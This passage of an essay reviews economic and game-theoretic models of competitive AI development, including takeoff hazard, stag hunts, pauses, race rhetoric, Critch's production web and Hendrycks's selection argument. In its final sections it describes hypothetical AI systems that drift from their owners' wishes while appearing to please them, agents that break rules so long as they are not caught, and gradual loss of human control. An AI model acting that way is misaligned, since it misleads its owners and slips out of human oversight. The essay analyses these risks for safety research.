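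Extra rivals help because a developer that relaxes its restraint slightly is less likely to win against many competitors, while its own death is just as bad for it however many others die. These figures describe only the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because once one rival has dropped all restraint, no other developer can reduce the danger by holding back.

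*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But competition can also make firms wait too long, because they hope to learn from rivals' experiments without paying for their own. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a firm gains from being first and how much it can learn by watching.

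### Two reasons to hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the pressure to race during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever they choose.

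Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so one percent a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Part of the hazard comes from having a capable system in use, and part from each jump to a more capable one whose behavior nobody knows yet.

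Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each jump in capability. In the baseline, a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But slower development also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer, so a delay makes the takeoff safer only if what researchers learn outweighs the extra exposure. Each additional month of delay reduces the danger by less than the one before, until the drawbacks of another month outweigh its benefits.

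How far developers slow down depends on two forces. One is competition for a commercial prize, which makes up half of what the developers have at stake. The other half is the value of their businesses, which they keep no matter who wins the prize. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are tied wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third when all three are tied.

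The other force is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three have at stake. A developer that speeds up considers the threat to its own stake but ignores the equal threat to each of its two rivals, so it accounts for only a third of the danger it creates.

The two forces multiply each other. To a developer, finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent of its stake because money is worth more the sooner it comes, and another 2.5 percent because the odds of winning the prize improve, for a total of 2.75 percent. Since the developer counts only a third of the danger, it will accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by three times that total, or about 0.083.

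A rule that sets the same research share for every developer removes both forces. All three finish together and one of them still gets the prize, so hurrying gives nobody a better chance at it. Setting one rule for all three also means counting the danger to all of them, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

The table shows where developers end up in Gan's baseline. The "smallest cut" is the smallest reduction in hazard that would make another month's delay worthwhile. The takeoff period of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

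| | Smallest cut | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Even with a research share of only 0.06 percent, the takeoff period is less than four times as long as in the race. Computing power keeps doubling, so a slow developer reaches the later stages with far more of it than a racing developer would. Extra computing power also has diminishing returns, so a developer has to quadruple the amount it uses for research to double its pace.

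Whether the contest or the externality matters more depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction achieved under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and then removing the contest accounts for the other 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share, averaged over the two orders, is 65 percent.

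Neither order is correct, because most of the harm from each force comes from amplifying the other. To get developers to count the full danger, a government could, for example, make them liable for their rivals' losses. In this model, that policy alone would help a good deal, but the chance of catastrophe would still be one in three.

### How the number of developers changes Gan's results

With two developers instead of three, each uses 11 percent of its computing power for research, the takeoff period lasts 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, each uses all the computing power left over from safety research, the takeoff period lasts 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. Adding a developer gives each of the others one more rival to win the prize from, and each developer then counts an even smaller part of the danger it creates.

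Gan and Polborn disagree because they make different assumptions about how much of the shared danger one developer controls. In Gan's baseline, the industry's total hazard at any given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers, so each of five developers controls only a fifth of it. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the rest raises the danger for everyone by the full amount, even if it has a hundred rivals.

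Polborn's assumption fits a danger that depends on a single unknown threshold. He begins with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, whose scientists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If that were possible, the first large enough explosion would bring disaster on everyone, whoever set it off. Accidents with AI seem closer to Gan's assumption, since each developer trains its own systems and any of them could go wrong.

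Gan also considers a version where each developer brings its own fixed amount of hazard. The incentive to compete is then strongest with three developers and weakens as more join, so each may do less research. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers, because something can go wrong in more places.

### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require, and the other two respond in their own interest, they cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would bring.

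Milder restraint by one developer has a similarly limited effect. If one developer goes down to 10 percent research, the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

The main reason is that the other two developers remain dangerous. They do slow down somewhat, because with one competitor almost out of the contest, each wins about half the time and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But when one of three developers slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each developer keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In the baseline it is worth exactly three times as much, so the rivals don't change their speed.

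This makes voluntary commitments look weaker than in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment. A promise by all three developers wouldn't hold by itself either. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay cuts the hazard by only 0.25 percent, but a developer acting alone needs a cut of 8.3 percent to make the month worthwhile, so each would gain by breaking the promise.

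### Publishing everything at once

Gan finds that if every developer immediately published all its findings on capability, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. This goes against the usual worry that open research speeds up a race.

All three developers would then work from the same frontier, and a discovery by one would help the other two just as much. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would also stop distorting their choices. Each developer would still count only a third of the danger from its research, but that research would also bring its own finish forward by only a third as much, because progress would depend on what all three do. Since the benefit would shrink as much as the cost, each developer would give the two the same relative weight as under the common rule.

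Actual releases fall short of this in several ways. A developer that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. Any research it keeps secret gives it another reason to hurry. Published findings also reach developers abroad, whom Gan's model leaves out. Requiring developers to disclose their safety spending wouldn't have the same effect, because their discoveries would stay secret.

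Gan's result also depends on the assumption that sharing doesn't speed up research. Progress at the common frontier depends on the average effort of the three developers, so three that share everything advance no faster than one working alone with the same effort. In Burtsev's model, developers build on each other's discoveries, so sharing does speed up progress. Openness could therefore both reduce the wish to race and make research more productive. Which effect is larger would depend on how much developers learn from each other, which neither model measures.

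### Which numbers Gan assumed

The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe for racing developers are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a worked example based on the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The number of companies and the estimate of how much safety rules would help come from the same example. The 69 months and the 5.8 percent are the model's results and show how much slower and safer the same developers would be under a common rule if the inputs were right.

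Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards an early finish until the model produced that share. The model therefore can't show that a commercial contest drives real developers. It does imply that if they really go that fast when a month's delay would cut the hazard by 8.3 percent, something besides impatience and the externality must be pushing them, because those two together explain only 0.75 percent.

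If the technology is less dangerous, the externality becomes a larger factor than the contest. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, or 44 percent on average.

If the danger is below about 12 percent, the explanation fails, because impatience and the externality would push developers past 50 percent research even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for that case should be higher. Still, someone who thinks the danger is 5 percent has much less reason to see a trap, because a month's delay by racing developers would then cut the hazard by only 0.31 percent, barely more than the 0.25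 percent needed to make the delay worthwhile under a common rule.

A takeoff period shorter than about 13 months is also a problem, because no strength of contest then makes 50 percent an equilibrium. The same total danger falls into fewer months, and each month with a dangerous system in use adds so much risk that hurrying through can be safer than going a little slower. If its rivals chose 50 percent, a developer would do better by nearly stopping or by going at full speed. If the contest stays as strong as in the baseline, all three developers race at the maximum.

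The case for slowing down also depends on safety research making progress. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, so even a common rule wouldn't slow developers down. If safety research is more productive than in the baseline, the race becomes less deadly, but developers respond by going faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

The same thing happens if a rule makes every developer spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety. Developers put all the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. If the rule also limited every developer's research, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

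A common rule may also have to be less strict than the one in the baseline. If it could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe 47 percent. That is much lower than the 75 percent without a common rule, but far above the 5.8 percent under the baseline rule. Even the baseline rule is best only for the developers, because Gan leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe, which would favor going even slower, and what customers would gain from having better AI sooner.

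Finally, each developer in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. It can't wait for a rival to hold back before doing the same, or speed up again to punish a rival that doesn't.

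## When will competitors hold back without being forced?

Real developers, unlike those in Gan's model, watch each other and can change course. Joint restraint can then be an equilibrium if the danger is large enough and they expect each other to hold back.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does, but in a stag hunt the best choice depends on what a player expects the others to do. Game theorists take the name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others does best to wait for the stag, but one who expects them to leave should go after a hare too.

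The two-developer example turns into a stag hunt if racing ahead alone becomes less attractive, for example if the risk of an accident cuts the payoff for going fast against a slow rival from 4 to 2.5.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A goes fast | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both going slow and both going fast are equilibria, because neither competitor gains by changing pace alone. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will go slow with probability p, going slow brings A 3p + (1 − p) on average, and going fast brings 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Going slow is better only if p is above two thirds, so A may race even if it prefers that both go slow and thinks B probably will.

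In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined it (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). That position fits both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. A company that was sure the others had paused would pause too in a stag hunt but carry on in a prisoner's dilemma.

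### How dangerous the technology has to be

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when restraint is an equilibrium in a race between two firms. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any time, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms share a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

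A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability rises at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold. If both pace themselves at speed g, they stay on the threshold, face no danger, and see their profits grow at rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at the higher rate α − β, but the firms face a hazard λ. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits and λ to the rate at which the firms might lose everything. Pacing pays at least as well when

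λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 per year. The calculation assumes a constant hazard, but the danger may grow as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the changing hazard.

The table applies their formulas to this example, with a constant hazard above the threshold and future profits discounted at 0.3 a year. Values are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

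| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.13 | 4.5 | 4.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.35 | 4.5 | 2.2 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.05, the firms race because both earn more than they would by pacing, so they aren't in a multipolar trap. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits, so their result doesn't rule out large losses for the public.

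Racing can remain an equilibrium above 0.12 because a firm gives up more by slowing alone than by slowing together with its rival. When both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up some growth from its own capability but loses less to its rival. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α, or 0.30 in the example, and its rival keeps reducing its profits at the full rate. Slowing alone also reduces the danger only if the firm is ahead, because the hazard depends on the frontier. Between 0.12 and 0.30, a firm therefore does best to race if its rival always races.

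Above 0.30, the danger is large enough that a leader at the safety threshold would gain by staying there for a while, even though its rival keeps racing from behind. "Always race" is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. A firm that speeds up gets ahead for a while, but its rival never holds back again. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to racing. Backward induction ruled out pacing in the five-round example, but it doesn't here because there is no known last round.

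Restraint gets harder once the frontier has moved well past the threshold. Firms can pause until safety catches up, but they still face the hazard while they wait. With a hazard of 0.20 in the example, two firms that are level will wait only if safety can catch up within about 1.3 years. Otherwise they race, even under the strategy that supports pacing when firms start at the threshold. Competition could therefore ratchet capability past the point where firms would slow down voluntarily.

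Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that pace themselves can then move faster. If g rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the two cutoffs fall to 0.06 and 0.15. In Gan's model, by contrast, more productive safety research makes developers go faster. Patience also makes restraint easier if the hazard rises during the race, because patient firms care more about the later, more dangerous years.

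These cutoffs alone can't tell us which range the AI industry is in. That would require estimates of how much capability adds to profits, how much rivals reduce them, how fast safety advances and how dangerous the technology is, and Fudenberg and Koh don't give any.

### What competitors can see of each other

AI companies can develop a model internally for some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag L between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. Its rival first sees the capability at deployment, so a firm that secretly speeds up can race for a time L before its rival responds. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which its rival can't close if both race from then on.

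In the example, pacing fails at a hazard below 0.12, however short the lag. At 0.13, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, it survives a lag of up to about three months. At 0.20 the limit is about 2.3 years, and at 0.30 or more pacing can survive any lag. For this version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh use a looser kind of equilibrium, which doesn't require a firm's plan to make sense after every possible surprise. Joint racing is an equilibrium of this kind however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal progress.

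In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race was safest when developers had no such information, because they used it only to decide when to cut corners. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can instead use it to reward rivals that hold back and punish those that don't.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but can't start again. The danger comes from new advances, and firms can keep using what they have already built without further risk. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, both firms gain by going on when the hazard is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.5, both would be better off if both stopped, but each would carry on if the other did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.5, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops too, as in a stag hunt.

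If both firms instantly see when the other stops, they never go past the point where the hazard reaches 0.5. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and will then prefer to stop too. Backward induction therefore ends the race here, although it led to five fast rounds in the earlier example. The race still continues past 0.2, partly because a firm that has stopped for good can no longer punish a rival that carries on.

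When firms learn of a rival's stop only after a delay, each prefers to stop second, so that it never loses ground to a rival that is still advancing. If delays are very long, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. If they are short enough, both firms eventually stop, but they may overshoot. Fudenberg and Koh find that the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

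Firms may also suspect that their rival is irrational and would never stop, however dangerous the race became. Fudenberg and Koh model a case where each firm would stop right away if it expected the other to. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. The chance that they race forever falls with the square of the chance of facing an irrational rival, so making irrational rivals a tenth as likely makes an endless race roughly a hundred times less likely.

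Faster monitoring can backfire when firms trust each other moderately. It reduces what a firm loses by waiting to be sure its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops at once. Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because each firm can then count on its rival to respond quickly if it stops first. An agreement that speeds up monitoring only somewhat might therefore do less good than its designers expect.

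### Leaders and laggards

Competitors are rarely evenly matched, and the one behind may have the most to gain from breaking a pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the technology, which harms both states. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a loss of control is C.

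Suppose the winner takes everything, so that a safe loss is worth 0, and there is little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then reduce to two conditions:

- If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when C ≥ 5.2q − 1.
- If the rival races, a state should still pause when C ≥ 19.7q − 1.

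For two equal states, q is 0.5, so the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Suppose instead that one state is ahead and would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader pauses at any C if its rival pauses, and even if its rival races when C is at least 1.4. The laggard pauses only if C is at least 3.6 when the leader pauses, and only if C is above about 16 when the leader races.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal states | One state clearly ahead |
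|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is 2, the laggard races because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. After allowing for the risk of losing control, racing is worth 0.21 to it and pausing 0.12. When C is 5, racing against a paused leader is worth only 0.04, so the laggard pauses. Two equal states still need to trust each other at that point, but a clear leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so both pause.

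Pausing also becomes more attractive if the gap between winning and losing is smaller or if the outcome is harder to predict. Doubling the uncertainty in the model cuts the lower threshold for equal states from 1.6 to about 0.8, because racing then does less to improve a state's odds of winning.

This supports a narrower claim than the word "moratorium" suggests, because a joint pause in the model still ends with one of the two states safely gaining superintelligence. A ban with no end date would remove that possibility, so states would have less reason to accept one. The states also choose only once, so the model can't show whether a pause would last.

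Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly worry about losing control. They point to open letters, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. These show concern, but they don't show that any government thinks losing control would be bad enough to pass the threshold. President Trump also revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

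A state may have another reason to wait if it can learn to use the technology more safely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states whose knowledge rises by chance over time through three levels. At the highest level, a state can deploy the technology without risk. At the level below, it can already deploy a powerful version, or a weaker one that it understands better. If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. If one state wins safely, the other loses e, which again stands for enmity.

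Consider two states at the middle level that could deploy the weaker version now. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of ending the race, including a 1 percent chance of ending it in disaster. If both wait, each expects to lose half the time, for an average loss of e/2, where e is enmity. Deploying early avoids that loss in the 10 percent of cases where the race ends, but adds a 1 percent risk of disaster. It is worthwhile only if 0.1 × e/2 is more than 0.01, so e must be above 0.2. Less hostile states can both wait until the technology is safe, even without a treaty.

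Hostile states may behave differently, especially if one of them is behind. A laggard that hates to lose and still has a reasonable chance of winning may deploy a version of the technology it barely understands. If the laggard caught up, it could get the same performance at lower risk, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. A runner who is hopelessly far behind gives up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead always helps, but that model assumes a careless laggard does no harm unless it wins.

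Safety research can also make such a race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, one state is at the middle level and the other at the lowest. Both wait at first if deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent, but both deploy it immediately if the risk is below about 17 percent. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once both states are deploying, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

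Stafford and colleagues mostly report the safest equilibrium, but some of the races they model also have more dangerous equilibria. The gap between the safest equilibrium and the others is largest when the temptation to cut corners is moderate. Each state then holds back if and only if it expects its rival to do the same, as in a stag hunt.

### Can talk of a race create one?

If expectations can decide whether competitors race, what people say about a rival may matter as much as its actions. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of describing AI development as a race from those of an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the story of a race between the United States and China for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", as Transformer reports, and warned that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

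The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Developer A goes slow if it thinks there is a 70 percent chance B will too. If alarming speeches lower A's estimate to 60 percent, A races, and B then has reason to race too, although neither developer's payoffs have changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because both would race anyway. The argument therefore works only if the competitors would hold back when they trusted each other.

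American officials and companies have promoted the idea of a race. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Lawfare, by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

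There is less evidence that China's government is racing toward superintelligence. Its main AI plan, AI+, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Transformer reports that the government also hasn't made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for such a project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that China doesn't yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely believed. The paper adds that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip exports to China.

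The evidence that such talk changes what rivals do is weaker. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. The remark fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, but it comes from one person and doesn't show that any Chinese developer sped up.

Critics reply that the rivals' investments are real. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued against a moratorium by pointing to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two other Chinese AI companies, have also said they want to build AGI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had themselves accepted that the language reflected "real shifts in strategy", such as companies' competition for researchers and China's goal of leading the world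 in AI.

Transformer answers that the Chinese companies spend a fraction of what their American rivals do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba's $53 billion plan makes that comparison less reassuring, because that much money can pay for serious competition even if American companies spend far more.

Heavy spending shows that companies are competing, but not that competing serves their interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines champions playing fierce chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Competitors can likewise race because each expects the others to, even if all would do better by holding back.

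Correcting a false alarm would not undo everything it had caused. A government that built data centers because of it would still have them, and its rivals would have to take them into account. Better relations between the United States and China might also do little to slow the leading American companies. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the actual race to AGI is mostly among those companies.

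## Can the race carry on with no one steering it?

Talk of a race can change what companies and governments do, but some processes continue much the same whatever any one participant decides. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, called them robust agent-agnostic processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the group reaches the restaurant even if different people lead along the way. Critch notes that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk a single member out of it.

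### The production web

Critch applied the idea to AI in a story about what he calls the production web. Researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff, and some firms replace their chief executives with it. One firm then builds a similar assistant for engineers, which also upgrades the management software. Within a few years, software and robots do nearly all the work at most of these firms, and the employees leave with generous retirement packages.

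Each firm automates to keep up with automated rivals, which negotiate and deliver faster. Automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, until they need nothing from outside companies. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Customers get cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the firms do harm. By the time people agree that the firms no longer serve them, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humanity dies out.

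In Critch's second version, firms automate engineering before management. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever speeds up the slowest step.

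Replacing any one firm changes little. If a firm in the web brought back its human managers, its customers would move to faster rivals, which would expand to serve them. Critch describes the pressure to compete as a control loop. The loop makes up for a firm that drops out, much as a thermostat makes up for an open window.

A single firm matters less when there are more of them. If the web consists of a hundred equal firms, losing one cuts output by only 1 percent, even before its rivals expand. In Gan's model, which has only three developers, one that nearly stopped its research achieved 27 percent of the safety gain from a common rule. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so it looks more like Gan's case than like a web of thousands of firms.

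Critch recommends designing individual AI systems to strongly resist pushing people aside, and also reducing the competitive pressure on everyone. He also cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, so the control loop doesn't always have the same effect.

### Would firms act against their owners?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the story skips a step. If every firm's AI did what the firm's shareholders wanted, it would still automate the firm, trade with other automated firms and produce as cheaply as it could. But if the shareholders were running out of drinking water, it would spend the firm's money on water. Christiano argued that competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but doesn't determine who gets the proceeds.

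Christiano thought the proceeds would stop reaching people only if the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what their owners wanted. There is a hint of this in Critch's story, where the firms' real objectives lie in opaque networks that companies had tuned for productive business practices. The disaster would then come from a failure to make each AI serve its own owner, a problem researchers were already trying to solve.

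Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly. The meetings keep its decisions close to what the board wants, but they slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop checking in. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. The board accepts this to stay competitive, though every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings. The boards are in the same position as the developers in the two-developer game, except that they give up control over the company instead of safety. Critch added that antitrust law can hinder an agreement between the boards.

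Christiano considers this chief executive plainly misaligned, because it keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants. A well-aligned system would explain where things were heading and hand back resources whenever its owners asked. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If a system preserved 99.99 percent of its owners' intentions at each of a million steps, practically nothing would remain at the end. This assumes that the errors add up in the same direction and nobody corrects them.

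Carl Shulman, who took part in the same discussion, doubted that governments would stand by. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China make up about 40 percent of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry. Such powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than human extinction. He argued that if their AI advisers told them the truth, they would have the motive and the means to stop the process, and that they are few enough to strike a bargain. Critch still saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single power or system taking over the world at no more than about 3 percent.

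Christiano and Critch disagree largely because they differ on how much of a burden it is for a firm to keep its AI faithful to people's interests. Christiano thinks the burden is very small once researchers know how to align an AI with one owner, so he would work on that alignment problem first. Critch expects even a small check to disappear if it slows a firm down and its rivals skip it, so he would put more effort into ways for firms and countries to reach agreements.

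### How selection works without intention

Cautious firms' share of an industry can shrink even if no board ever yields to pressure to automate faster. Suppose firms that automate quickly grow by 30 percent a year, cautious firms grow by 20 percent, and the fast firms start with 10 percent of the industry. The ratio of fast firms' business to cautious firms' business then rises each year by a factor of 1.3/1.2, or about 1.083.

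| Year | Fast firms' share | Average growth of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 22.0% |
| 20 | 36% | 23.6% |
| 30 | 55% | 25.5% |

No firm has changed its policy, but most of the industry now automates quickly. Someone who saw only the averages might think managers had become less careful. The cautious firms have little reason for alarm, since each has grown to 237 times its original size in thirty years.

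How fast this happens depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If the fast firms grow 30 percent a year and the others 20 percent, the fast firms need about 27 years to take half the industry. If they grew only 25 percent a year, they would need about 54.

Christiano believes the real gap is far smaller. He estimated that someone who saves 95 percent of their income in a world where the average is 99 percent would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, they would lose only about a third. The cautious firms in the example do much worse, falling from 90 percent of their industry to less than a quarter by the time it has grown 10,000-fold.

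The two cases differ because the cautious firms give up a third of their growth, while Christiano's saver gives up about 4 percent. If the cautious firms gave up only 4 percent, they would grow by 28.8 percent a year, and the fast firms would need almost 240 years to take half the industry.

Critch agrees that supporting people costs little in the long run. He is more worried about the early years, when a ruthless group within one country could make that country more productive and push a rival country to copy it, in steps too small to alarm either government. If copying moved 5 percent of the cautious business to fast automation each year, the fast firms would have half the industry after eight years, instead of 27 without copying. But copying is a decision, so people have more chances to intervene in a process that depends on it than in one that runs on growth alone.

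Selection can also raise the industry's average growth only so far. In the example, the average can approach 30 percent but never pass it, because no firm grows faster than that. For competition to keep raising capability, someone or something has to produce new, faster variants.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development will supply such variants. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three if developers build many different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy those that do well. These conditions can hold outside biology, as they do for web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and its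 newer browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

Selection also doesn't require anyone to want the result. In one of Hendrycks's stories, most firms tell their AI agents not to break the law, but a few tell them only not to get caught. The second group has more options, so it earns more and its agents spread. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whatever they intend. A parasite called the lancet liver fluke is selfish in the same sense, because it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant, but bears the ant no ill will.

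Hendrycks expects selection to speed up as AI systems begin to design their successors. A human generation takes decades, but many generations of software could pass within minutes. People would have less and less influence over each new version, and the least constrained systems would improve fastest.

The weak point of this argument is the step from selection to selfishness. Lewontin's conditions make it likely that some AI systems will spread faster than others, but they don't determine which traits will help them spread. Hendrycks lists both being useful to users and merely appearing useful among the traits that spread. Which of the two spreads more depends on how well buyers can tell them apart.

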